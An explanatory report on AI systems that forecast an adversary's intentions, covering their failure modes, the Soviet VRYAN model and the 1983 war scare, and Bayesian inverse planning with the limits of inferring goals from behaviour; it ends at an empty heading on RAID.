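# AI Systems That Forecast an Adversary's Intentions: How They Fail and How to Oversee Them

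## What these systems forecast and who uses them

An intent forecast is an estimate of what an opponent plans or will choose to do. Intelligence services, counterterrorism agencies and military planners have long made these estimates by having people read reports and argue about them. Since the Cold War, some have given part of the work to computers. The programs range from weighted checklists to large language models (LLMs), which are AI models that are trained on large amounts of text and can write, reason and play a role. Users want enough warning to prepare for an attack or prevent it.

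Analysts distinguish an opponent's capability, or what it is able to do, from its intention, or what it plans to do. Capability is easier to measure because tanks and fuel depots show up in satellite pictures, and two analysts who count them should get roughly the same number. Intentions are known only to a few people, who have reasons to hide them. Those people may disguise preparations for an attack as an exercise, change their minds the night before, or not have decided yet. A division massed on a border is therefore good evidence that a government could invade but much weaker evidence that it will.

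*Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025), a joint study by an American think tank and a security centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, identifies two main obstacles to predicting geopolitical events with AI, which are scarce and inconsistent data and the difficulty of predicting people's decisions. Leaders act on impulse or seize an opening, and people who intend to deceive leave little data for training a model. Some events are set off by people nobody was watching, like the fruit seller whose self-immolation started the Arab Spring. The study suggests that a model may correctly flag a country as volatile and still struggle to predict when somebody will act. A policy brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that decision-makers want AI to reduce their uncertainty about an adversary's intentions, among other things, but advises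 them to leave judgements about intent to humans.

A warning system errs when it warns of an attack that never comes (a false alarm) or fails to warn of one that does (a miss). Interpreting either kind of error requires the base rate, which is how often the event happens in the relevant population before considering particular evidence. If five in every thousand country-months contained an invasion, a program that always answered "no invasion" would be right 99.5% of the time but miss every invasion, so accuracy alone means little here.

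Real attacks are rare, and much of the practice with these systems takes place in wargames. A wargame is a simulated conflict in which players make decisions for each side and rules or umpires determine the results. By convention, Red is the opponent's side and Blue is one's own. In Millennium Challenge, a $250 million American exercise in 2002, the Pentagon put the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper in command of Red, an Iran-like power. The organisers had expected America to win, but he sank the Blue fleet in ten minutes, according to Just Security's *What A War Game Already Told Us About Iran*. A person or program playing Red forecasts the opponent's choices one move at a time.

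### Four kinds of system

The simplest design is a weighted index, such as the Soviet VRYAN model of the 1980s. It automates indications and warning, the intelligence practice of watching listed signs, such as troop movements, for early notice of an attack. Experts draw up the list and give each sign a weight. Observers or sensors supply the current readings, and the program computes a score, S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where each x is the reading on one sign and each w is its weight. Users compare the score with a threshold or with last month's score. The score is not a probability, so a score of 70 does not mean a 70% chance of attack. It also cannot distinguish an opponent preparing to attack from one preparing to defend itself, unless the experts found signs that differ between the two.

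Statistical models trained on event data estimate their weights from past cases instead of relying on experts to set them. Event data are records of who did what to whom, where and when, which people or programs extract largely from news reports. Modellers add economic figures and, increasingly, satellite imagery and social media. Fitting the model identifies combinations of inputs that preceded past coups or battles, and the model applies them to current data. Balakrishnan and colleagues distinguish three products that these models are meant to provide: an instability score for a whole country, years ahead; the likely outcome of an expected event such as an election, weeks to months ahead; and the location of an event, days to weeks ahead. Much of this output is not strictly an intent forecast, because it estimates how often one kind of event follows certain conditions without representing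 anyone's plans.

A game-theoretic opponent model starts from choices. Its designers specify the sides, the moves open to each, what each side can see and a payoff for every outcome. The program searches for a course of action that does well against an opponent who is also choosing well, and revises it as the game unfolds. It produces a move or a plan, which can be used to predict what the adversary will do or to play the adversary's side against people. The American military's RAID program of the 2000s tried to predict enemy moves in a broadly similar way. If the payoffs don't match what the real opponent values, even a correct calculation will produce the best plan for an opponent with different goals.

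LLMs take text as input and produce text as output, so users can give one a dossier and ask what the opponent will do, with or without a probability, or they can tell it to play the opponent and read its reply to a described situation. League and Dawson (2026) used the second method in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, with AI players as Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed countries in a long border dispute. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, a paper on LLMs in strategic wargames, lists other uses, including writing scenario branches and ruling on ambiguous actions. Matlin warns that a model that both plays and umpires determines what an actor attempts as well as what happens in the game as a result. Balakrishnan and colleagues are more hopeful and expect such models to propose scenarios that an analyst committed to one view would overlook. They also call the models less susceptible to human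 cognitive biases, a questionable claim because the models are trained on human writing.

### Known uses in 2025 and 2026

Governments disclose these systems through speeches, contract notices and press releases, which usually describe what a tool is for but not how well it works. The clearest case of an LLM for reading intentions is at the CIA. According to The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a reprinted New York Times report, the agency spent two years developing a tool that lets analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. The tool supports the leadership profiles analysts use to try to predict leaders' behaviour. Nand Mulchandani, then the agency's chief technology officer, praised how cheaply and quickly it had gone into production but gave no figure for how often the virtual leaders had correctly predicted what the real ones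 would do.

The CIA has since expanded its use of AI, though not demonstrably for forecasting intent. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes that report as the work of AI alone. Ellis also promised analysts AI "coworkers". Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports him saying that the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts" but will help draft key judgements. These are an assessment's main conclusions and often include an estimate of what a foreign government means to do, so helping to draft them is closer to doing the analysts' thinking than Ellis's distinction suggests.

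Britain's use of AI for strategic warning was similar but more modest as of April 2025. Balakrishnan and colleagues interviewed officials in Britain and the United States and found that strategic warning in both countries was still mainly human work, with AI tools used for particular jobs and none adopted on a large scale. They found no system anywhere that could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. American warning concentrates on China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, while British analysts must also follow middle powers and internal conflicts, especially in the Commonwealth. The researchers expect AI-generated scenarios to be especially useful for places that intelligence services usually neglect. According to *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (Johansson and Riihonen, 2025), a NATO research group on military uses of LLMs is still evaluating what those uses should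 be.

Military planning has moved faster, at least according to announcements. In March 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit gave Scale AI a prototype contract for Thunderforge, a planning system for the American commands in the Indo-Pacific and Europe. The unit said the system would include LLMs, AI-driven simulations and "interactive agent-based wargaming" (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2025). According to Defense One (2025), its purposes include anticipating threats. Two months later, Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) reported that the Indo-Pacific command was about to use the Thunderforge work in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy.

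The Pentagon, now called the Department of War, also has two projects whose official descriptions come close to mentioning an adversary's intent. Ender's Foundry is meant to speed up AI-enabled simulation so that American forces stay ahead of adversaries who also have AI. Project Grant is meant to move deterrence from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". Deterrence works by changing what an opponent chooses to do, so a tool for it presumably contains some model of how the opponent chooses, though the official description doesn't mention one.

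Wargaming is the use of these systems that people outside government can see most clearly. The U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* describes a two-week game that ended on 27 March 2026 and had more than 150 participants, including allied planners. The Marine Corps then announced a tournament of people against a machine, scheduled to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027. The machine opponent, made by a company named Strategy Robot, uses computational game theory. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Marines advertise it as unscripted, meaning that it anticipates the players' actions and adjusts its strategy during play. Playing well in this way is different from playing as Beijing or Tehran would, so a Marine who learns to beat this opponent has not necessarily learned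 anything about facing one that plays like either government.

### Target selection in the Iran war

Much of the 2026 reporting on AI in war concerns targeting rather than forecasting intent. During Operation Epic Fury, the American air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February, US Central Command used Palantir's data-fusion program, the Maven Smart System, together with Anthropic's LLM, Claude. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) puts the result at roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 strikes over 38 days. Maven's core functions are to generate targets, match munitions to them and assess the damage, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026). Those tasks depend on knowing what is at a given location, which is different from predicting what Iran's leaders will do next.

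Accounts of Claude's role differ. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders used the combined system to generate lists of targets ranked by importance, whereas Defense One describes Claude as an interface that helps coordinate Maven's other parts and does not itself recommend targets. The Wall Street Journal's list of Claude's uses, quoted by Olson (2026) in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, includes "simulating battle scenarios", which suggests some forecasting. Simulating a battle requires assumptions about what the enemy will do, so someone or something must have supplied a guess at Iranian choices. There is little other evidence of forecasting, and it would be a mistake to cite the Iran war as a test of intent forecasting.

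The missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, which killed more than 170 people, shows how an error about the present differs from an error in a forecast. By Central Command's preliminary account, American intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long since become a school. Klare calls it unclear whether AI played any part. Either way, a check against up-to-date imagery might have caught the error before the launch, but imagery cannot show what Tehran will decide next week.

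### Three gaps between the output and the need

"Alignment" in AI research usually means getting a system to do what people want. For intent forecasts, it means that what a system is built, trained or scored to produce matches what the people acting on its forecasts need to know. That match can fail in three places.

Developers score a system on past cases, and its users apply it to new ones. Past cases are an unreliable test for LLMs, because a model that "predicts" the 2022 invasion of Ukraine has very likely read about it. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) avoids this leakage by using the 2026 Middle East war, which began after the tested models' training data ended, with 42 checkable questions spread over 11 points early in the war. This test is much fairer, but it covers only one war. Older kinds of model have few past cases to learn from. Weather forecasters, by contrast, have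 abundant data, and even a cyclone is an extension of ordinary storms, as Balakrishnan and colleagues point out. They call for data on tens of thousands of conflict events, while most existing collections hold dozens or hundreds of samples at best.

The systems also change faster than a record of their performance can build up. Kane and Chaudhry report that Pentagon strategy since January 2026 requires adoption of new frontier models within 30 days of release. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes a wholesale change of supplier for classified work after the department's dispute with Anthropic. Crises that would test a forecaster occur every few years, and by the time one does, the model under test may be several versions out of date.

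A second mismatch arises when training rewards plausible output but the user needs accurate output. LLMs learn to continue text as people would have written it, and then to give answers that people rate highly. An analyst questioning a virtual president can tell at once whether an answer sounds like him, but may not learn for years whether he would really act that way. Kane and Chaudhry cite a test on which frontier models made up answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Those figures come from a 2025 benchmark and should not be taken to describe current models, but Kane and Chaudhry's concern that fluent recommendations may lead users to defer to them does not depend on the figures. *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* (Cohen, 2026) goes further and argues that even an LLM that mirrored human decisions in a wargame would fail to capture how weird real people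 are. Game-theoretic opponents have a similar problem because they are designed to win, while the real adversary may be bad at winning or may not want the kind of win the designers assumed.

The system forecasts what will happen, and the user has to decide what to do. Under the simplest rule for acting on a forecast, a precaution is worth taking when p × L is greater than C, where p is the probability of attack, L is the loss the precaution would avert if the attack came, and C is the cost of the precaution. The forecast supplies p, but not L or C. At p = 10%, an ambassador might sensibly send families home. The same 10% would be a terrible reason for a pre-emptive strike, because C would then include starting a war when there was a 90% chance that no attack was coming.

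The rule treats p as fixed, but mobilising may frighten the opponent into attacking or persuade them to hold back. An official deciding whether to mobilise therefore needs separate estimates of the chance of attack if Blue mobilises and if it does not. For each past crisis, the training data record only what happened after the choice that was made.

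## The Soviet VRYAN model and the war scare of 1983

In the 1970s the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, built a weighted index to warn of an American nuclear attack. It called the program VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB), an independent panel that advises the American president, described how the program worked in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990). Its members read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials, but never saw the program's individual data elements. Censors blacked out many of their sources in the version released in 2015.

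### From 40,000 elements to one score

According to the PFIAB, the model began operating in 1979. It was meant to measure the "correlation of forces", a Soviet term for the overall balance of power between the two sides. The KGB reportedly told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess this balance without such a program.

Military and economic specialists first decided what to count. They reportedly chose military, political and economic factors that Soviet officials thought had been decisive in the Second World War, and the resulting database held about 40,000 weighted elements. A KGB unit of about 200 people entered fresh data. The State Planning Committee supplied classified figures on the budget, the labour pool, natural resources and currency reserves. The software then expressed Soviet power relative to American power, which the designers fixed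 at 100. The PFIAB gives no formula, but a scale on which 60 meant 60% of American power implies something like this:

R = 100 × (Soviet power ÷ American power)

The specialists considered the Soviet Union safe from an American first strike at a score of 60 and thought 70 would give a desirable margin. They treated 40 as the critical threshold. By 1984 the score was 45. The Politburo reportedly received monthly results.

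Because the score was a ratio, it could fall while the Soviet Union was getting stronger. If Soviet power grew by 10% and American power by 20%, a score of 50 would drop to about 46, even if nobody in Washington was considering war.

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military chiefs were to tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. The declassified text then mentions a pre-emptive Soviet attack, but the start of that sentence is blacked out, so the attack could have been a plan, a prediction or one informant's opinion. The PFIAB found no evident link between the model and any military operational plan, and no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the model's results. It could not establish how much VRYAN influenced the Politburo's thinking, but suspected that the model appealed to the top leaders because almost all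 of them had trained as engineers.

### A premise that no score could test

KGB analysts treated a comparison of strength as a warning of attack because they assumed that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it ever became clearly superior. The program could estimate how close the Americans were to superiority, but it could not check what they would do once they had it. It would have produced the same score of 45 whether Washington was planning a first strike or had ruled one out.

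Waiting would not have tested the theory either. As long as the score stayed above 40, the theory predicted no attack. If the score had fallen to 35 and no attack had come, an analyst could have said that the Americans were waiting for a better moment. A real test would have needed past cases of clear superiority, some followed by an attack and some not. The most obvious case counted against the premise, since the United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union.

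The model also relied on factors that had decided who won the Second World War. These may help a good deal in predicting who would win another long war but very little in predicting who would start one.

The score may still have measured strength roughly correctly. American simulations that approximated VRYAN suggested that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their wartime objectives. An accurate measure of Soviet weakness would have made the warning more convincing, but it would not have supported the assumption about American intentions.

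It is uncertain how much of this system existed in 1983. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the historian Simon Miles uses East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet records to argue that the project, which he calls RYaN, was still at the research stage. In October 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told East German colleagues that "central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". The list of 292 indicators was not final until 1986. This evidence is hard to reconcile with a model already running in 1979. The two accounts may describe different parts of the programme, one an index of national power and the other a system for analysing signs of attack, but neither source says so. If Miles's account is correct for the whole programme, the score of 45 came from a prototype.

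### Operation RYAN and its circular reporting

Operation RYAN, the collection effort linked to the index, looked for immediate preparations for war rather than slow changes in national power. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of his officers that the new Reagan administration was actively preparing for war and that a nuclear first strike was possible. He made strategic military intelligence the agency's top collection priority. Staff had until November to prepare the first instructions, and some field officers thought the rush had produced poor ones.

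In February 1983 Moscow sent its stations in NATO countries a standing order with seven immediate and thirteen longer-term tasks (National Security Archive, 2013). Some were sensible, such as watching missile depots and lines of communication. Others required officers to check blood bank stocks or keep an eye on the heads of churches and banks. Miles found other proposed warning signs in East German files, including unusually full car parks at the White House and officials abruptly leaving dinners. Stations also had to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new.

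At least in London, officers seem to have reported signs they did not believe. According to the PFIAB, none of the political officers there who worked on RYAN thought an attack was imminent, and two told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They also thought their station was partly to blame because it had sent alarmist reports to satisfy headquarters. In March 1984 the station took a story about a cruise missile exercise from a British newspaper and cabled it to Moscow as a top-priority item "of strategic importance". It also passed on a story about a local campaign for blood donors because blood drives were on the list, and Moscow praised that report as especially interesting.

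A report should change an estimate only if it is more likely to arrive when an attack is coming than when one is not. The relevant quantity is the likelihood ratio:

P(report | attack preparations) ÷ P(report | no attack preparations)

An officer who forwards every story about blood donors because Moscow has asked for them will send about as many in peacetime as before a war. The ratio of the two is then close to 1, so even fifty such reports should not change the estimated likelihood of war, although in Moscow they would look like mounting evidence. The PFIAB calls the result a "self-reinforcing cycle", in which worried leaders demanded more reports, which worried them further.

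The evidence for this cycle has limits. Much of it comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain and escaped there in 1985. The most vivid examples date from 1984, so they cannot explain what Moscow thought in November 1983. The station also wasn't always eager to please. It often missed its fortnightly deadline, and Moscow had to send reminders.

### Able Archer 83

The autumn of 1983 was already tense. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and in late October American troops had invaded Grenada. The United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet planners believed these missiles could reach Moscow in about eight minutes. Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, was seriously ill.

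From 7 to 11 November NATO held Able Archer 83, its annual rehearsal of the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The exercise was the last part of a larger series, Autumn Forge. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) describes the fictional scenario, in which fighting begins in Yemen, and Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway later fall to a Soviet offensive. The 1983 exercise tested new release procedures and simulated moving NATO forces from normal readiness through successive alert stages. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board heard that some American aircraft had taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

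The Soviet response was larger than in earlier years. Air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. Soviet forces flew more than 36 intelligence missions, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to delivery units. From 4 to 10 November the affected air forces suspended all flights except intelligence missions. The PFIAB thought this was probably meant to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. The KGB told its stations in Western Europe to look for signs of an impending nuclear attack.

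Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, learned of the air alert and recommended that American forces not raise their own readiness. He didn't know about the Soviet fears at the time. The PFIAB calls the decision ill-informed but fortunate, because an American alert could have looked to Moscow like the preparation it was searching for.

The PFIAB had "little doubt" that the exercise genuinely worried the Soviets but found it hard to gauge how much. Some forces appeared to be preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike, but American intelligence detected no large-scale mobilisation of the kind it expected before a war.

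### The American estimates of 1984

In a joint estimate in May 1984, six months after the exercise, American intelligence agencies first examined whether Soviet leaders feared war. They believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict, and they explained the talk of war as propaganda against American policy and the new missiles. A second estimate in August repeated the judgement in almost the same words.

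The analysts' main argument was that a government expecting an attack would have done more than alert selected air units. The PFIAB noted that the analysts had never specified what cautious defensive preparations would look like. Some intelligence officers later told the board that Moscow might have been trying to improve its readiness without provoking the attack it feared, in which case a limited alert was to be expected. The analysts also appear to have assumed that units they had no information about had not raised their readiness, so they in effect treated missing intelligence as evidence of calm.

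The May estimate acknowledged that information about the Soviet leaders' state of mind was inadequate and that it was still uncertain how the Politburo made decisions. Analysts had also been unable to study in detail how Moscow had assessed recent NATO exercises. Deep in the text, the estimate conceded that the Soviet fear might be real and might come from Soviet planners assuming that Washington shared their own doctrine of surprise and striking first. Assuming that an opponent thinks as one does oneself is called mirror-imaging. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, made a similar mistake. He knew that the idea of an American strike was preposterous, so he doubted that the Soviets could fear one.

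Between the two estimates, the CIA's director, William Casey, took the fear more seriously in a memorandum to Reagan. It listed practical measures the Soviets had taken, such as converting tractor plants to make tanks and ending military support for the harvest. Casey argued that the costs of these measures made the Soviet expressions of concern look more genuine. His argument was reasonable, but costly preparations could also have served a long-planned military build-up, which was the August estimate's explanation.

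The PFIAB accepted that a reasonable analyst in 1984 could have thought propaganda was the most likely explanation. It objected to the analysts' certainty, because dismissing a real fear would have been much worse than taking a false one seriously. It wanted analysts to set out rival explanations, with rough odds for each and the risk of wrongly rejecting it. This criticism holds even if the 1984 analysts were right about what Soviet leaders believed, and some historians now think they were.

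### How real was the war scare?

Fritz Ermarth, who wrote the May 1984 estimate, still believed that the Soviets had been "just rattling their pots and pans". Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, came to disagree, concluding that Moscow may not have expected an attack that November but did seem to consider the situation very dangerous. The National Security Archive argues that the fear was real and that Soviet leaders also used it for propaganda. In *Apocalypse Averted*, the journalist Fred Kaplan (2021) goes further, writing that newly released State Department documents show the superpowers came closer to nuclear war than historians had known.

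Miles rejects the story of a near miss, and he draws on much more evidence from the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. An East German military overview showed detailed advance knowledge of the exercise script and stated that the nuclear phase did not reflect NATO's real view of the situation. The Czechoslovak report on Able Archer was barely more than a page long. East Germany's best-placed spy at NATO headquarters saw no sign of preparations for war. The Politburo discussed only domestic business at its meeting on 15 November. Andropov was too ill to attend such meetings, but his security staff recalled no emergency visits to his bedside.

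Miles also points to a false alarm on 26 September, when a Soviet satellite system reported a mass launch of American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, dismissed it, and the General Staff immediately accepted his judgement. Commanders who constantly expected a surprise attack would probably have questioned him.

Miles's argument from the timing of the Soviet alert is less secure. He says the alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise moved to simulated nuclear use, and reasons that frightened commanders would not have stood down then. The PFIAB says the flight suspension lasted until the 10th, and says only that the alert was over by the 11th. Historians have also disagreed about the timing of the exercise. Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017), a letter to the journal *Survival*, corrects an article that said the exercise began on 2 November.

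Both sides rely on witnesses who had reasons to slant their accounts. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a senior General Staff officer in 1983, accused Gordievsky of inventing stories to improve his standing in the West. Nobody has found the telegram that Gordievsky said he saw during the exercise, although the KGB's archives have never been generally open to scholars. Former Soviet officials might not want to admit that they had nearly panicked. Several said they had never heard of Able Archer, which proves little because Soviet analysts knew the manoeuvres as Autumn Forge. Akhromeyev did not remember the name Able Archer, but he listed Autumn Forge among the most dangerous NATO exercises. He also said nobody had considered war imminent.

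The evidence that Soviet leaders had a lasting fear of American superiority is strong. It includes the KGB's annual reports and Andropov's warning to the American envoy Averell Harriman in June 1983 that war could come through miscalculation. The evidence that they expected an attack within days that November is much weaker, and Miles's case against that claim is more convincing. In July 1981, two months after his alarming speech to the KGB, Andropov had told the head of East German state security that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". He thought it wanted enough superiority to force the Soviet Union into checkmate without fighting. If he meant this, Andropov did not fully accept the premise behind the VRYAN model, even though he had launched Operation RYAN.

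Joseph Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, supports Miles and warns against reconstructing Soviet beliefs from American files. He also doubts that the episode shows how safe nuclear deterrence was, since a familiar annual exercise may have been a weak test and another crisis might have gone worse. Reagan, however, believed that the fear was real. A week after the exercise, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so paranoid about being attacked that Washington ought to tell them nobody intended to attack. Torigian says this belief helped persuade Reagan to seek a more stable relationship with Moscow.

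## How a program infers intentions from behaviour

Inverse planning is a method for inferring goals from observed actions. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed it as an account of how people understand one another. An observer assumes that other people act more or less sensibly to get what they want, and works out which goals would explain their actions. Modellers who use this method have to write down their assumptions about how an adversary's goals lead to actions. VRYAN's designers never had to estimate how likely the United States was to attack if it was stronger, because their score measured strength.

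The calculation uses Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The vertical bar means "given", and ∝ means "is proportional to". P(goal), the prior, is the probability of a goal before anyone has seen the actions. P(actions | goal), the likelihood, is the probability that an opponent with that goal would take those actions. P(goal | actions), the posterior, is the forecast. To calculate it, the program multiplies prior by likelihood for each goal on its list, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to 1.

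Most of the difficulty is in the likelihood. Modellers usually assume that the opponent is noisily rational, which means that better actions are more likely but mistakes happen. The standard formula for this is called softmax:

P(a | g) = exp(β × Q(a, g)) ÷ Σ exp(β × Q(a′, g))

Here a is the observed action and g is the goal. Q(a, g) is how well the action serves the goal in the current situation, minus its costs, and exp is the exponential function. The sum Σ runs over every action a′ open to the opponent, including the observed one. The number β sets how rational the opponent is. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and at a very high β the opponent almost always picks the best one.

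Researchers choose priors to suit the task. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which infers goals from written descriptions, gives a higher starting probability to goals that take less effort to reach. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023), which deals with animated characters, starts with all hypotheses equally likely. Equal priors would be a strange choice for a border crisis, because if the only hypotheses were attack and no attack, the program would put the chance of attack at 50% before observing any troop movements.

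### The same troops, two forecasts

Suppose analysts think there is a 90% chance that an opponent is bluffing to win concessions and a 10% chance that it is planning to attack. Satellites then show troops massing at the border. The analysts believe an attacker would mass troops with 90% probability, and a bluffer, who might just make threatening speeches, with 30% probability. Multiplying each estimate by the initial probability gives 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for attack and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for bluff, so the chance of attack is now 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.27), or 25%.

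Other analysts, looking at the same pictures, think massing troops is too expensive for a bluffer and put the probability that a bluffing government would do it at 0.05. The product for bluff falls to 0.045, and the chance of attack is 0.09 ÷ 0.135, or 67%. Only the assumption about the opponent has changed, and satellite pictures can't show how often a government that was only bluffing would have sent the troops.

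A change in β alone can have almost the same effect. Suppose that, compared with keeping troops in barracks, massing them is worth 2.2 units more to an attacker and 0.85 units less to a bluffer. With β at 1, the softmax formula gives roughly the first analysts' probabilities and a 25% chance of attack. With β at 3.5, a bluffer seldom wastes money on massing troops, and the forecast rises to about 70%. An expensive move therefore looks more threatening to an observer who thinks the opponent is highly rational, and experiments suggest that language models overestimate human rationality.

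The forecast also depends on which goals are on the list. An opponent may mass troops because it expects to be attacked. If the second group of analysts gave this explanation a prior of 20%, subtracted from their prior for a bluff, and thought a frightened government had an 80% chance of massing troops, their forecast of attack would drop from 67% to 32%. *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (Gurney, 2026) describes the general problem that an agent that reasons well but misjudges what kind of contest it is in may solve the wrong problem and act on the answer with confidence.

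Better data on human choices would help with estimating the likelihood, but a lot of it is needed. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) reviews attempts to predict how people make a very simple decision, choosing between two gambles. With 90 pairs of gambles to learn from, psychologists' models tended to beat machine learning. With 210 pairs, fairly generic machine learning models won, and with more than 10,000, a neural network beat all the existing psychological theories. No government has records of 10,000 border crises, and the experimenters also knew the payoffs.

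Some newer programs take the likelihood from an LLM. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot must infer what a human partner is trying to build. For each candidate goal, the LLM describes what the person would plausibly do, then judges how well this fits what the person has done so far. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) uses an LLM only to supply the context and leaves the inference to a probabilistic model. Both designs can handle situations that nobody has coded by hand. In a border crisis, though, no analyst would have chosen the likelihood of 0.05, so there might be nobody to ask why it wasn't 0.3.

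### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal goals

In the border example, analysts decided in advance how each kind of opponent behaves. A more ambitious program would learn both an opponent's goals and how it pursues them from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this is impossible without further assumptions.

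Three objects describe an agent. The policy π is what the agent does in every situation. The reward function R measures how much the agent wants each thing it could do or bring about. The planner p is the agent's way of turning wants into actions, including all its biases and mistakes, so that p(R) = π. An observer sees π and wants to infer R without knowing p, which is a bit like knowing that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to name the first.

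The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner maps the reward function to π. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce π. More observation doesn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the whole policy.

Some of the explanations that fit are absurd. Suppose a government masses troops, negotiates and then withdraws. It might have no goals and act by reflex, it might want each action only for its own sake at the time, or it might always choose what it hates most. Any sensible explanation also has a mirror image that fits equally well, in which both the goals and the planner are reversed. A government that wants peace and pursues it skilfully behaves exactly like one that wants war but always picks the action least likely to bring it about.

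Scientists often deal with this sort of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so its minimum length is roughly that of the policy itself. The absurd explanations add only a few lines to that minimum. A believable explanation adds much more, such as how strong each bias is and which decisions it affects. A preference for short programs therefore favours the absurd explanations. It also can't rule out the mirror image, because reversing both parts adds only two minus signs.

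This part of the result assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that believable explanations are longer, but they don't prove it. The point about the mirror image doesn't depend on that argument.

People often agree about each other's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this is consistent with the theorem because people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone, which they call normative assumptions. One example, from Gorman and Armstrong (2022), *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. This is so obvious that programmers might never think to include it. Such assumptions can also differ between cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann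 cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

Softmax is also an assumption of this kind, because it rules out the perfectly incompetent government. It allows for random mistakes, but a mistake that an opponent keeps making will look like a goal. If an army leaves its tanks near the border every autumn out of bureaucratic habit, the program will conclude that the government wants them there. Researchers have had some success inferring preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sightedness, but only after deciding which biases to look for.

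The theorem limits forecasting less than it may seem to. All the competing explanations fit the same policy, so an observer who knew the policy could predict every move without knowing the opponent's goals. Intelligence services never know the whole policy. They have seen an opponent in a few crises and have to forecast its behaviour in a new one, where explanations that fit the old crises equally well may lead to different predictions. They also need to know the opponent's goals if they want to change its mind, since a promise not to intervene may calm a frightened government but encourage an ambitious one.

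### What documents and intercepts add

States leave evidence beyond troop movements, including documents, speeches and messages that other states sometimes intercept. This evidence doesn't change the formal result, because writing a memo is also an action, and the theorem already assumes that the observer sees every action.

In practice, intercepted private communications help a great deal, because relying on them requires only a modest extra assumption. Officials who think nobody is listening usually describe their plans accurately to the colleagues who have to carry them out. An intelligence service can partly check this assumption by comparing orders it intercepted in the past with what the units then did. The check works better for plans than for ultimate aims, which may never lead to any particular action. Andropov's private remark in 1981 that Washington was "not willing to start a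 war" is better evidence of what he believed than the alert of Soviet aircraft in 1983.

A government's statements to its enemy are much weaker evidence. Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational?*, sets out the standard game-theory result for two sides with opposed interests when the sender faces no penalty for lying. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, the message carries no information and the receiver ignores it. If the message helped the receiver, it would hurt the sender, who would stop sending it.

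States also differ from the single agent in the theorem because their ministries and factions want different things. An intercepted message from the defence ministry may accurately show what the generals want to do even though the president has not decided.

### RAID and the wargames of 2005

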